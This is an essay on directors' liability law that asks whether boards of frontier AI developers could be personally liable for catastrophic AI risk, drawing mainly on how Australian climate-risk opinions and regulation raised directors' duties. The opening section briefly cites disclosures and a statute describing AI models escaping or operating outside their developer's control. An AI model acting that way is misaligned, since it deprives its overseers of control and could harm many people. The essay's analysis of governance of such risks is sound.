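# Could Directors Be Personally Liable for Catastrophic AI Risk? The Climate Precedent and Its Limits

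## What directors owe the company and when they pay personally

Directors' liability law determines when directors must pay for a company's failures with their own money or be barred from serving on boards. For most of its history, it concerned fraud, insolvency and badly handled takeovers. Over the past decade, lawyers have tried to extend it to climate change. From 2016, Australian barristers, and later Australian regulators, took the view that a careful director must consider climate change. Campaigners and shareholders sued on that basis, mostly without success. Similar questions now arise about artificial intelligence, especially for frontier developers, the few companies (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

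The question of personal liability arises now partly because one AI company has warned investors of the danger in writing. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed its share prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company reported concerns, some from its own staff, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned of models "operating outside of our intended controls" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commission declared the registration statement effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and two days later the company closed a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. OpenAI is less far along. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market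 debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that it had filed a draft confidentially and had not set a date.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that a model contributes to mass death or very large damage, either because someone misuses it or because it acts outside its developer's control. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the scenarios: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious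 crimes without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The threshold of 50 people is far below an existential disaster, and a single airliner crash can exceed it. This low threshold is useful for company law because it covers disasters after which the company, its shareholders and the courts still exist.

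### What a board does, and for whom

A board sets a company's strategy, appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and oversees management, but it does not run the business day to day. Many directors are non-executives, who hold no management job and learn most of what they know about the company from papers that managers send them. In *It's tough being a director*, a March 2026 speech, Joe Longo, then chair of Australia's companies regulator, complained that members of the public and of parliament often miss this. He said people tell him that directors should face severe penalties whenever a company behaves badly, but that bad corporate conduct does not always mean a director has breached a duty.

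Directors do not owe their duties to the public. Under section 170(1) of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006*, a director owes the general duties "to the company". Australian law is the same in substance, and Delaware judges describe the duties as owed to the corporation and its stockholders. If a terrorist uses an AI model to plan an attack, someone injured in the attack may have a claim against the developer, but not against its directors for breach of their duty of care, because they did not owe that duty to her.

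Harm to outsiders is still relevant to directors' duties when it also harms the company, through damages, fines, a lost licence or lost customers. *Criminal and Civil Frameworks for Imposing Liability on Directors* (2025), a survey of six legal systems by the law firm Allens for the Australian Institute of Company Directors, cites a hypothetical from a 2016 judgment by Justice James Edelman, in which a director who decides to have the company discharge large volumes of toxic waste might breach the duty of care. Anyone suing an AI company's board would have to make roughly the same argument about a dangerous model.

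Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which widens what its directors must consider. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. But Delaware's public benefit statute gives affected outsiders no claim of their own against the directors and leaves enforcement of the balancing to shareholders.

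### Care, loyalty and the three tests

Lawyers divide directors' duties into care and loyalty. The duty of care concerns how well a director does the job, which includes reading the papers, asking questions and weighing risks. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the director serves, and it includes acting in good faith and avoiding conflicts of interest. How much a director has to pay personally can differ greatly depending on which duty they breached.

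In Australia, section 180(1) of the *Corporations Act 2001*, available free online from AustLII, sets out the duty of care and diligence. A director must act with "the degree of care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise" as a director of a corporation in the same circumstances, with the same office and responsibilities. A judge would therefore measure the head of a frontier developer's safety committee against a reasonable person in that role at a similar company, not against directors in general.

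In the 2026 judgment on the casino company Star Entertainment that Longo quoted, Justice Michael Lee assessed whether directors had taken enough care by weighing the foreseeable risk of harm to the company against the benefits it could reasonably expect and the difficulty of addressing the risk. This test suits catastrophes poorly because it counts only harm to the company. The expected benefits of a new frontier model run to billions of dollars, while a company can lose no more than it has. On a strict reading, a disaster that kills a million people counts about the same as one that only bankrupts the developer.

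Under the business judgment rule in section 180(2), courts do not second-guess an informed, honest and disinterested business decision. The director must have made the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, with no material personal interest in it. According to a guide from the Parliament of Australia, directors must also inform themselves to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe the decision serves the corporation. The guide adds that since Justice Austin's ruling in *ASIC v Rich*, lawyers have generally accepted that the rule works only as a defence, so directors must prove they met these conditions. The defence has rarely succeeded. According to the article *Still a sleepy hollow*, a director first relied on it successfully in 2015, fifteen years after its introduction, in a case where the regulator had failed to prove carelessness anyway. The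 rule also protects only judgments, so it would not cover a board that never discussed whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

Section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a British director to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge that may be expected of someone in that role, plus any extra knowledge the director actually has. According to the official notes on *Section 174*, courts once expected no more than the director's own abilities allowed, and later added an objective minimum borrowed from insolvency law. An eminent machine-learning researcher would therefore have to meet a higher standard than a retired banker on the same board.

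Section 172 imposes a duty of loyalty. A British director must act in the way that he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for its shareholders as a whole. The director must also have regard to other factors, which according to Gepp Solicitors include long-term consequences, employees, and the effect of the company's operations on the community and the environment. These factors give public safety only weak protection because they are "clearly subordinate" to the company's success, according to NHS Wales' *Directors' duties and liabilities*, a guide for board members. A director who honestly weighed the danger and went ahead has probably complied.

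Delaware matters most for AI, because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company and its directors. Delaware's duties of care and loyalty come from judges' decisions. Breaching the duty of care requires gross negligence, and the business judgment rule creates a presumption in the directors' favour that the person suing has to overcome. The duty most relevant to disasters is oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up and then monitor a system that reports serious risks to the board. It dates from the Court of Chancery's 1996 *Caremark* ruling. In *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, Irvin, Tucker and colleagues stress how much a shareholder has to prove, since the standard is bad faith, meaning a knowing disregard of the duty. Delaware judges treat such a failure as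 a breach of loyalty, and that classification determines whether directors pay personally.

### Who can sue

In Australia, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that Longo chaired, can take directors to court itself. Allens found no counterpart in Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or Delaware, all of which rely almost entirely on private lawsuits. For a breach of section 180(1), ASIC can ask for a penalty of up to A$1.65 million or three times the benefit the director gained, whichever is greater. It can also ask the court to ban the director from managing companies and to order compensation for the company. Carelessness alone is not a crime under the section, but directors who breach the duty of good faith dishonestly or recklessly can be imprisoned for up to 15 years.

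ASIC often establishes directors' personal liability by showing that the company broke the law, then arguing that a careful director would have prevented the breach. Lawyers call this stepping-stone liability. Allens cite a study that found ASIC succeeded in 72% of such claims between July 2001 and March 2020. All of those wins involved breaches of the corporate and financial statutes that ASIC administers. Its one attempt to build a case purely on another law, a breach of trust under a Queensland act, failed in 2016. A case based on an AI safety statute would be new.

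In the United Kingdom and Delaware, shareholders usually sue directors through a derivative claim, a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, with any money going to the company. British shareholders can bring one under Part 11 of the Companies Act, according to the Chartered Governance Institute, but they need a judge's permission to continue it. Allens quote two scholars who concluded that directors of British public companies "[have] run virtually no risk" of a damages suit for breach of duty, though a court can still disqualify a director for up to 15 years. Delaware has many derivative claims. A shareholder there must either ask the board to sue or give specific facts showing that most of its members could not consider the request impartially, and many claims end at that point.

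### What stands between a director and payment

Say a claim gets past the business judgment rule. A Delaware director still has three protections left, and they fit together.

The first is exculpation, a clause in the company's charter that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. *Director and Officer Protections*, a note by the law firm Stradley, reproduces the statute that allows it, section 102(b)(7). The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts not in good faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Since 2022 a charter may protect senior officers too, but not against derivative claims. So a chief executive can still owe the company damages for grossly careless management, while an equally careless non-executive director owes nothing.

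Indemnity is the company's promise to reimburse a director for legal costs and, sometimes, for the judgment itself. Under section 145 of Justia's *2023 Delaware Code*, the company may pay everything when an outsider sues a director who acted in good faith. In a derivative claim, which is brought on the company's behalf, it may generally pay only the legal expenses, because the director would owe any judgment to the company itself.

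Insurance fills that gap. Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but Irvin and colleagues note that the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment that no one can appeal, or an admission. A director who settles first keeps the cover. (Whether insurers could bear the underlying disaster is another matter, and Anthropic has warned that they might not.)

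Careless Delaware directors seldom pay personally because the company's charter excuses carelessness, and directors who acted in bad faith seldom pay because their cases settle with the insurer's money. The remaining risk falls on a director whom a court finds, after a trial, to have knowingly ignored a duty. Australia and the United Kingdom give companies much less room to protect directors, chiefly through section 199A of Australia's Corporations Act and section 232 of the UK's Companies Act.

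| What the company may do for a director | Australia | United Kingdom | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse carelessness in advance | No | No | Yes |
| Reimburse damages owed to the company | No | No | No, though it may pay legal costs |
| Reimburse a regulator's penalty | Not for breach of duty | No | Yes, if the director acted in good faith |
| Buy insurance | Yes, except against wilful breach | Yes | Yes, even for sums it could not reimburse |

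### Three meanings of "due diligence"

Writers on boards and AI often say that directors must do "due diligence". The phrase has three legal meanings, and each protects different people.

Sometimes the term loosely means the general duty of care, which a director owes to the company and a regulator or shareholder enforces.

In workplace safety law, due diligence is a duty in its own right. Section 27 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act requires each officer of a business to exercise due diligence to make sure that the business meets its safety obligations. Those obligations cover workers and other people whom the work puts at risk, and an officer who fails in this duty can be prosecuted even if the company lost nothing. Of the three meanings of due diligence, this one comes closest to a personal duty to protect the public.

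Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company's directors when a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits something material, without having to prove intent. Directors have a due diligence defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. Since 18 November this has applied to Anthropic's board. Because Section 11 punishes misleading investors, a soft warning about catastrophe exposes directors to liability that a blunt one would protect them from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's warning was soft. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he reads the company as "downplaying the danger quite a lot". But a blunter warning would also be more useful to a shareholder who later sued over a disaster and had to prove that the board knew of the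 risk.

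## The legal opinions that made climate a directors' duty

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act does not mention climate change, and in 2016 no Australian court had decided whether a careful director had to consider it. That October two Sydney barristers, Noel Hutley SC and Sebastian Hartford Davis, addressed the question in a memorandum, *Climate Change and Directors' Duties*. The Centre for Policy Development, a think tank, commissioned it with the Future Business Council, a business group, according to the centre's *New legal opinion and business roundtable on climate risks and directors' duties* (2016). Sarah Barker and Maged Girgis, solicitors at MinterEllison, instructed the barristers. Hutley and Hartford Davis updated their advice in 2019 and 2021, and a different team of barristers extended the argument in 2026.

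### What a barrister's opinion is

Barristers in Australia and England are specialist advocates whom clients normally reach through a solicitor. A client that wants to know where it stands before anyone sues can have its solicitor ask a barrister for an opinion, which is a written view of how a court would probably answer a legal question. An opinion usually stays private and binds nobody, and a judge who later faces the same question may ignore it. No opposing lawyer has tested it, so its weight depends on the author's standing and the soundness of its reasoning. The "SC" after Hutley's name stands for Senior Counsel, a rank reserved for leading barristers.

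### From foreseeable harm to a duty

The barristers divided climate risk into two main kinds. Physical risks come from the weather and the sea, for example when storms damage property or interrupt trade. Transition risks come from the shift to a lower-carbon economy, when new laws, technologies or investor preferences reduce the value of a company's assets. In *New legal opinion connects directors' duties and climate change risks*, an account for members of the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), Petschler explains how the barristers reasoned from these risks to a legal duty.

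A risk is foreseeable in law unless it is "far-fetched or fanciful", which is a much lower standard than being likely. The barristers thought many climate risks had probably met it already. They then had to connect those risks to the company, because a director's duty of care covers a risk only to the extent that it affects the company's own interests. A flood at the company's factory affects those interests, as does a new carbon law that forces its coal plant to close.

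From this they concluded that directors may take climate risk into account, since nothing in the law stops them from considering something that could matter to the company. They also concluded that in some cases directors should, because a director has to learn about whatever affects the business, and one who leaves out a foreseeable risk has not done so. Hutley and Hartford Davis (2019), in *Climate Change and Directors' Duties*, summarised their advice from three years earlier. Prudent directors should inform themselves, disclose the risks in the company's financial reports, and take whatever steps they see fit, given how grave and probable the harm is and how hard it would be to reduce.

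So probability affects what a director must do about a risk much more than whether the risk is foreseeable, which it hardly affects. Under the memorandum, directors of most companies had to do little more than find out about the risk, disclose it and decide how to respond. The barristers thought an insurer's directors would probably have to go further and act on strategy and planning.

A director would struggle to use disbelief in climate change as a defence, because a court asks what the director should have known. The barristers compared this with cases about asbestos and about HIV passed on through blood transfusions. Defendants could plead ignorance while the science was still developing, but once a reasonable person would have known of the danger, they were liable even if they had not known of it themselves.

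On the other hand, the business judgment rule might protect a director who took proper advice and decided to do nothing. That defence has rarely succeeded, but even without it, carelessness is hard to prove against a director with expert advice on file. The barristers concluded that it was "likely to be only a matter of time" before someone sued a director over a foreseeable climate risk that had demonstrably harmed a company.

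### How the benchmark rose

A standard based on what a reasonable person would do can rise without any change in the statute. In March 2019 Hutley and Hartford Davis argued that it had risen, and pointed to five developments since their first memorandum:

- Australia's financial regulators had started to describe climate change as a financial risk, in similar terms to one another.
- New reporting frameworks had appeared, above all the recommendations of an international task force on climate disclosure in June 2017.
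- Investors had brought climate resolutions at the meetings of the insurer QBE, the energy company Origin and the miner Whitehaven Coal.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported in October 2018 that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052.
- Scientists had become better at tracing individual extreme events to climate change, which makes lawsuits easier, and a New South Wales court had refused permission for a coal mine partly because of its emissions.

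The argument relies most on the scientific development. The panel had found that holding warming to 1.5°C would take economic changes of unprecedented scale. Those changes would cause carbon-heavy businesses to lose money, but without them storms, heat and rising seas would do more damage. The barristers therefore wanted directors to assess both outcomes, along with the physical changes likely under either, and said that the wide range of possibilities would not excuse inaction. They concluded that directors' exposure to climate litigation was "increasing, probably exponentially, with time". They gave no figures for this, so it seems to be a warning rather than a measurement.

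The regulators' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Updated legal opinion on climate change and directors duties* (2019), the Centre for Policy Development's media release for the update, credited the 2016 memorandum with "sparking a series of critical interventions by financial regulators". The update cited those interventions as evidence that the standard of care had risen. Its footnotes show that officials from the Reserve Bank, ASIC and the prudential regulator APRA had each given one of the cited speeches to the think tank itself. Still, the regulators' expectations were real, whoever had prompted them, and a standard of care depends partly on such expectations.

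Two years later, in *Climate Change and Directors' Duties*, Hutley and Hartford Davis (2021) called the existence of the duty "now uncontroversial". They were describing a consensus among regulators, investors and lawyers, and had no court ruling to cite. They then turned to how a director meets the duty, and wrote that it was no longer safe to assume that considering and disclosing climate risk was enough. In the exposed sectors, directors of listed companies also had to take reasonable steps to see that the company was managing the risk and keeping its public promises.

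Many of those promises were net zero pledges, in which a company promises to cut its emissions and offset the rest by a set date. Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it at the time, even if the company sincerely believed it or it later came true. Once a court treats the pledge as a statement about the future, the company has to produce evidence of its grounds. A director who allowed the company to make a groundless pledge may then face stepping-stone liability for the company's breach.

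This argument is easier to prove than the original one because nobody has to show that warming harmed the company. The harm is the lawsuit or penalty that the company's own statement brings on. The barristers did not want companies to respond by staying silent, and they thought the risks of inaction were profound. A company could make a pledge without a complete plan, but it needed a genuine intention based on reasonable grounds, and it had to be accurate about its progress. The barristers were wary of plans that relied on carbon offsets, citing research that demand for offsets could grow up to a hundredfold by 2050, which might make them much more expensive.

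### The international ruling and the 2026 opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It found that states have a duty under international law to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that this duty includes regulating private companies. Advisory opinions do not bind states. In May 2026, however, the UN General Assembly called on all states to comply with this one (Le Moli 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*).

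Climate Integrity, an Australian research and advocacy group, asked the barristers Higgins, Bush and Robinson what the ruling meant for company directors. In *Implications of the International Court of Justice's Advisory Opinion*, signed on 26 March 2026 and published in April, they found that the ruling had no immediate effect in Australia, where international law ordinarily applies only once domestic law adopts it. Any effect on directors would be indirect. The ruling makes governments more likely to restrict fossil fuels, the restrictions cost companies money, and directors can foresee that cost. As the cost becomes larger or more likely, directors may be expected to take more care.

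They had some evidence that this had started. In March 2026 the New South Wales government said it would stop considering applications for coal mines on new sites, after a state commission had cited the ruling in a report on coal. But the commission also expected world demand for thermal coal to fall, which would be reason enough by itself. The federal government, however, had approved an extension of the North West Shelf gas project in September 2025, with conditions, despite Vanuatu's warning that this would be an internationally wrongful act.

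*A legal opinion on climate risk* (Summerhayes, 2026), a sympathetic article by a former APRA executive, concedes that the joint opinion "does not shift directors' duties directly". Higgins and her co-authors had also revisited the 2016 prediction and found that, nearly ten years later, nobody had brought a climate claim against a director of an Australian corporation, though there had been claims against a pension fund trustee and an investment fund manager.

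### Why boards listened

Boards acted without waiting for a lawsuit, partly because the advice was cheap to follow. Petschler summarized the barristers' message as "little downside, and much potential upside" in considering climate risk and disclosing it. A consultant's report and an annual board discussion cost very little compared with potential personal liability. Publication also changed directors' legal position somewhat. If a court asks what a reasonable director would have known, directors will find it harder to plead ignorance once a senior barrister's memorandum has been widely read, even if the memorandum is wrong on some points of law.

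The think tank presented the memorandum on 21 October 2016 to more than 30 business leaders, fund managers, lawyers and regulators. The AICD listed BlackRock, Qantas, two of the big banks and ASIC among those represented. Russell Caplan, a former chair of Shell Australia who sat on the board of the rail company Aurizon, said afterwards that investors and courts would assume he had considered climate risk and ask him how. He added that this did not mean abandoning energy-intensive industries.

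Commercial law firms then passed the message to their clients. Allens' *A 'high risk' jurisdiction* (2020) warned directors about personal exposure but acknowledged that no Australian court had considered the question. King & Wood Mallesons also advised directors to inform themselves about climate risks. Lawyers abroad reached similar views under their own statutes. The Canadian *Hansell Climate Change Opinion* (2020) answered "clearly yes" to the question of whether directors must address climate risk. In New Zealand, the firm Chapman Tripp gave much the same answer, which caused a stir among directors, according to a column in the NZ Herald.

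### Advocacy in legal form?

A sceptical director could object that these legal opinions were a form of campaigning. The Centre for Policy Development openly wanted regulators to raise their expectations of companies. Barker, the solicitor who helped to brief Hutley, already had a view on the question, having published a paper in 2015 on directors' personal liability for inaction on climate change. The interests overlapped even more in 2026. Jennifer Balding, who instructed the three barristers, also chairs Climate Integrity, and Robinson had acted for Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands before the international court. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Climate Integrity publishes expert opinion on the ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the group's executive director hoped the document "encourages decision-making that accelerates companies' transitions away from fossil fuels".

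A client can choose the question and the barristers but does not write the answer, and these opinions include much that a campaigner would have left out. Higgins and colleagues stressed that the international ruling is not binding, that the law does not demand perfection, and that no general rule can tell directors what to do. Firms that act for large companies gave their clients similar advice, though their agreement counts for a little less than it seems because law firms gain from worried clients. Higgins has since become Australia's Solicitor-General, which suggests that the profession does not regard her as a campaigner.

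I think the reply succeeds for the reasoning and fails for the publicity.

The 2016 memorandum said that directors "could be found liable", but the newspaper headline was "Company directors to face penalties for ignoring climate". When the 2026 opinion came out, Balding went further than the barristers she had instructed, saying it was only a matter of time before the law recognised climate claims against directors personally.

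### Harm to the company, not to the climate

All four opinions share a limit that the publicity tended to obscure. Higgins and colleagues wrote that a director can breach section 180(1) only by exposing the corporation itself to a foreseeable risk of harm. Damage to the climate, or to the people who suffer from it, counts only if it in turn harms the company. But they read the company's interests broadly, including its reputation and its interest in acting lawfully, so a company could suffer harm in the legal sense without losing money.

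The duty therefore weighs most on companies that climate change hurts, which are often not the ones causing it. An insurer emits little, yet in 2016 the barristers used insurance as their example of a business whose directors would probably have to do more than consider the risk. A coal company's emissions mostly harm other people, so its directors have to worry mainly about transition risk, which depends on what governments do. Paul Fisher, a former Bank of England official, told the 2016 roundtable that a director could doubt that people cause global warming and still face the risk, so long as governments meant to act on it. If governments no longer meant to act, much of the coal company's transition risk would disappear, and so would a good part of what its directors had to consider. A frontier AI developer is closer to the coal company than to the insurer, since most of the people a dangerous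 model could hurt have no connection with the developer.

Directors weighing risk also take the profits into account. Higgins and her co-authors imagined a board that approves an expensive, emissions-heavy project, which later loses its value because the law or the market changes. The directors most at risk of liability are those who never considered that possibility, or who approved a sustainability report that left it out. A director who took advice, made sure the company disclosed the risk, and rationally judged the project to be in the company's interests would be much harder to sue, however much the project emitted.

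## How regulators and reporting rules turned the opinions into practice

Directors found the 2016 memorandum harder to ignore once the regulators who supervise Australian companies adopted its reasoning, first in speeches and then in written guidance. Parliament then passed a law that has required the largest companies to report on climate risk since 2025. In the United States, the federal regulator wrote a similar rule and then abandoned it.

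### Speeches, a template and a guide

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, acted first. In *Australia's new horizon*, a speech to the insurance industry's annual forum on 17 February, Summerhayes (2017) called many climate risks "foreseeable, material and actionable now". Foreseeability was also the first step in the barristers' argument. Summerhayes said his thinking had changed because of the memorandum, the Paris climate agreement and a draft report from an international task force on disclosure.

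Summerhayes wanted companies to do scenario analysis, which means working out how the business would fare in different futures. He thought the most important scenario was one in which governments hold warming below 2°C. Companies were free to conclude that their climate risk was small, but he suspected a flaw in any risk process that left climate out altogether. He also rejected the excuse that climate policy was too uncertain to plan for, since delay could make the eventual changes more abrupt.

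The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, set up the task force to help investors and lenders price climate risk. The task force's final recommendations, published in June 2017, asked companies to describe their governance, strategy and risk management, and the measures and targets they used. The governance section starts with how the board oversees climate risk. The framework was voluntary, but a board that adopted it and had never discussed climate change would have had to start doing so or disclose that it had not.

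Directors had more reason to listen to the corporate regulator, ASIC, because it can take them to court under section 180(1). On 18 June 2018 ASIC commissioner Price told an audience at the Centre for Policy Development that the memorandum "appears legally sound". In *Climate change*, Price (2018) left the final word to the courts but warned that directors who had "not even considered the issue" might struggle to use the business judgment rule. Some boards were holding back from the task force's framework because they feared investors would sue over scenarios that turned out wrong. Price did not think liability should be a major obstacle if the company used reasonable assumptions and disclosed them in full.

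*ASIC speaks up on climate change risks*, a note to members from the directors' institute AICD, treated the speech as a clear signal that climate deserved "proactive board attention". It added that APRA and the Reserve Bank had shown their support by being in the audience.

Few companies were yet doing what Price asked. ASIC's *Climate risk disclosure by Australia's listed companies*, published in September 2018, reviewed the reports of 60 of the 300 largest companies on the stock exchange. Only 10 named climate change as a material risk in their operating and financial review, the part of the annual report where such risks belong. Eight of the 10 were among the 20 companies ASIC had picked from the top 100. None of 25 recent prospectuses identified a physical climate risk. Some companies wrote little more than that they had considered the effects of climate change, and ASIC thought this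 gave investors no idea how deeply they had done so.

ASIC also searched about 15,000 annual reports for climate terms. The share using any of them fell from 22% in 2011 to 14% in 2017. ASIC suspected that the earlier figures were higher because companies then faced new carbon legislation, which would mean boards had been responding more to the law than to the climate. Among the 300 largest companies, the share rose from 38% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, the first full year after the memorandum, though a word count cannot show why.

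In February 2019 the stock exchange's Corporate Governance Council revised its principles to recommend that each listed company disclose whether it has a material exposure to environmental or social risks and, if so, how it manages them. A company may depart from a recommendation, but it has to explain why. In March Guy Debelle, deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, described climate change as a lasting trend in the economy, unlike a drought, after which output recovers. He asked nothing of boards directly, but his speech made the subject look less like activism. MinterEllison's *Act now or risk a 'Kodak moment' warns APRA* reports that Summerhayes thought a central bank and two regulators had made climate risk orthodox economics.

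That November Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge who had led a public inquiry into the banks, told another of the think tank's roundtables that he thought the relevant law on directors was clear (Hayne 2019, *Climate Change Round Table*). Like the memorandum, his remarks were not binding, but a company's lawyers would find it hard to dismiss a former judge of the country's highest court as a campaigner.

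APRA put its expectations in writing on 26 November 2021. APRA's *CPG 229 Climate Change Financial Risks* (2021) imposes no new requirements. It describes what a prudent board would probably do under the existing ones:

- Directors understand climate risk well enough to discuss it, with training if they need it.
- The board gives senior managers clear responsibilities for the risk and holds them to account.
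- It reassesses the risk periodically and takes it into account when approving strategy and business plans.
- It looks beyond the usual planning period.
- Where the risk is material, it sets limits on how much the institution will bear.

APRA added that a board should be able to "evidence its ongoing oversight", which in practice means keeping records. The guide leaves lending and investment decisions to the institution, so a bank could follow the guide fully and still lend to a coal mine.

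### How guidance raises the standard without changing the law

Section 180(1) stayed the same throughout, but guidance changed the evidence a court would have of what a reasonable director knew and what comparable boards were doing.

A director of a bank with many home loans in a flood-prone coastal town could plausibly have said in 2015 that nobody in her position treated rising seas as a matter for the board. By 2022 the bank's supervisor, APRA, had published a guide to what prudent boards do about that risk, and other banks had published accounts of doing it. A lawyer cross-examining her could use the guide to show that the risk was foreseeable, and the other banks' accounts to show that the precautions were practical and affordable. She could reply that her bank was small or its exposure minor, since APRA allows for size and complexity, but she would need minutes showing that the board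 had considered the question and reached that view.

The process also reinforces itself. Boards follow guidance partly because they fear a court will use it to judge them. Once enough boards follow it, it becomes ordinary practice, which lawyers can then cite as evidence of what a reasonable director does, as Hutley and Hartford Davis did in their updates.

This is arguably circular, because no court took part in it. APRA states that its guide is not legal advice and creates no enforceable requirements. A judge might give it little weight, though no Australian judge has yet had to decide how much it counts against a director. Still, a director who could spend an hour on climate risk has little reason to skip it in the hope that a judge will be lenient.

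### Reporting becomes law

In September 2024 parliament made much of the voluntary framework compulsory. The largest companies, known as Group 1, must publish a sustainability report for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025. Group 2 companies follow for years starting from 1 July 2026, and Group 3 from 1 July 2027. The reports follow an accounting standard, AASB S2, which is based on the task force's recommendations. A company must describe how its board oversees climate risk and test its plans against at least two scenarios, one with 1.5°C of warming and one with well over that.

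Unlike the guidance, this law created a new obligation, but it only requires companies to report on the risk, not to reduce it. Directors must make a declaration about the report, though for the first three years they need only declare that the company took reasonable steps to comply. A board that has done no work on climate therefore has to admit it or make a false declaration.

Parliament also dealt with the fear Price had heard from boards. For the same three years, private investors cannot sue over a report's scenario analysis, transition plans or estimates of emissions by suppliers and customers, although ASIC still can. Mallesons' *Mandatory Sustainability Reporting in Practice* (2026), a law firm's review of 23 early reports, cautions that directors must still take due care when they approve a report.

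### What boards did, and where the law stands

By 6 May 2026, companies had lodged 259 reports for the 2025 calendar year, 225 of them from unlisted companies (ASIC, 2026). ASIC reviewed a sample of the listed companies' reports and concluded that they contained more and better information than the earlier voluntary reports. ASIC's *Reporting and audit update issue 1* describes the voluntary reports as often repetitive and short on the assumptions behind their scenarios.

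ASIC still found weaknesses. Some companies told readers not to rely on the report when making investment decisions, which the law does not allow. Others had previously disclosed losses from extreme weather but did not identify similar future risks. By September ASIC had reviewed 40 reports, and *Insurers face gaps in climate metrics* (Cueto, 2026) reported that disclosure about the future still lagged.

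Boards seem to be doing more analysis than they publish. Eco News' *Australia's first mandatory climate disclosures reveal wide variation in approach, Finity finds* (2026) describes a review of 26 of the first reports by the consultancy Finity. Twenty-four companies went beyond the minimum scenario analysis and 70% used three or more scenarios, but the detailed findings rarely appeared in the public report. Companies may fear lawsuits, or they may want to keep their plans from competitors.

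Climate has also become part of how boards organise themselves. In Mallesons' *Greenwashing, governance and reform*, every company in the firm's review named its board as ultimately responsible for climate. About 88% listed climate or sustainability as a skill they wanted on the board and tied executives' pay to it, and about 60% had given directors training. More than half of the largest companies and their auditors hired outside experts to prepare for the new reports, according to the University of Sydney's *Climate reporting drives firms to build capability and seek external expertise* (2026).

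By comparison, 10 of 60 companies named climate as a material risk in 2018. The samples differ, and some of the later figures come from firms that sell climate advice, but the change is too large for these differences to explain. The figures measure discussion, training and paperwork. They are not evidence that any company took less risk or emitted less, and the guidance never required them to do either.

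The reporting law remains in force but has critics. In its 2026 budget, the Labor government announced a consultation on reducing the reporting burden while keeping the core requirements. ESG News' *ASIC Flags Early Sustainability Reporting Gaps as Australia Weighs Burden Relief* lists the topics, which include auditing and how much information large companies may demand from their suppliers. Dynamic Business' *Inside the fight over Australia's climate disclosure rules* reports that in October the conservative opposition proposed winding back parts of the regime. Repeal would end the declarations and might in time lower what counts as ordinary practice. Directors still could not claim ignorance, because APRA's and ASIC's warnings would remain on record.

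### The American rule that never took effect

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its own climate rule in March 2024 in a 3–2 party-line vote. The rule would have required public companies to report material climate risks and how their boards oversee them, and many larger companies to report emissions. Business groups and Republican state attorneys general sued. On 4 April 2024 the commission suspended the rule until the courts decided the case, and on 27 March 2025, now under Republican control, the commission stopped defending the rule, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026).

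The commission then asked a federal appeals court to decide the case anyway. The judges refused and told the commission that it was responsible for the rule's fate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025). On 29 May 2026, the commission proposed to rescind the entire rule. By then it had three Republican members and no Democrats, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The public could comment until 3 August, and the proposal appears to still be pending.

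The commission argues that Congress never authorized it to require such disclosures. It also argues, on policy grounds, that climate reporting strays "well beyond the policy concerns of the federal securities laws" (quoted in Dewey, *SEC Climate Rescission*, 2026). The chair, Paul Atkins, wants disclosure rules to avoid "the practical effect of prescribing corporate behavior", in the words of Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Price had welcomed something close to that effect, and recommended the task force's report to directors as a way to manage climate risk as well as disclose it.

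The commission may also weaken pressure from investors. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) describes a planned change to the rules on shareholder proposals. These proposals do not bind a company, but boards may feel they have to take them seriously.

American companies remain subject to some climate disclosure requirements. According to the law firm Venable, older rules may still require a company to disclose climate matters that are material to it. California's SB 253 also required many large companies that do business in the state to report certain emissions by 10 August 2026, whatever the SEC decides, according to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

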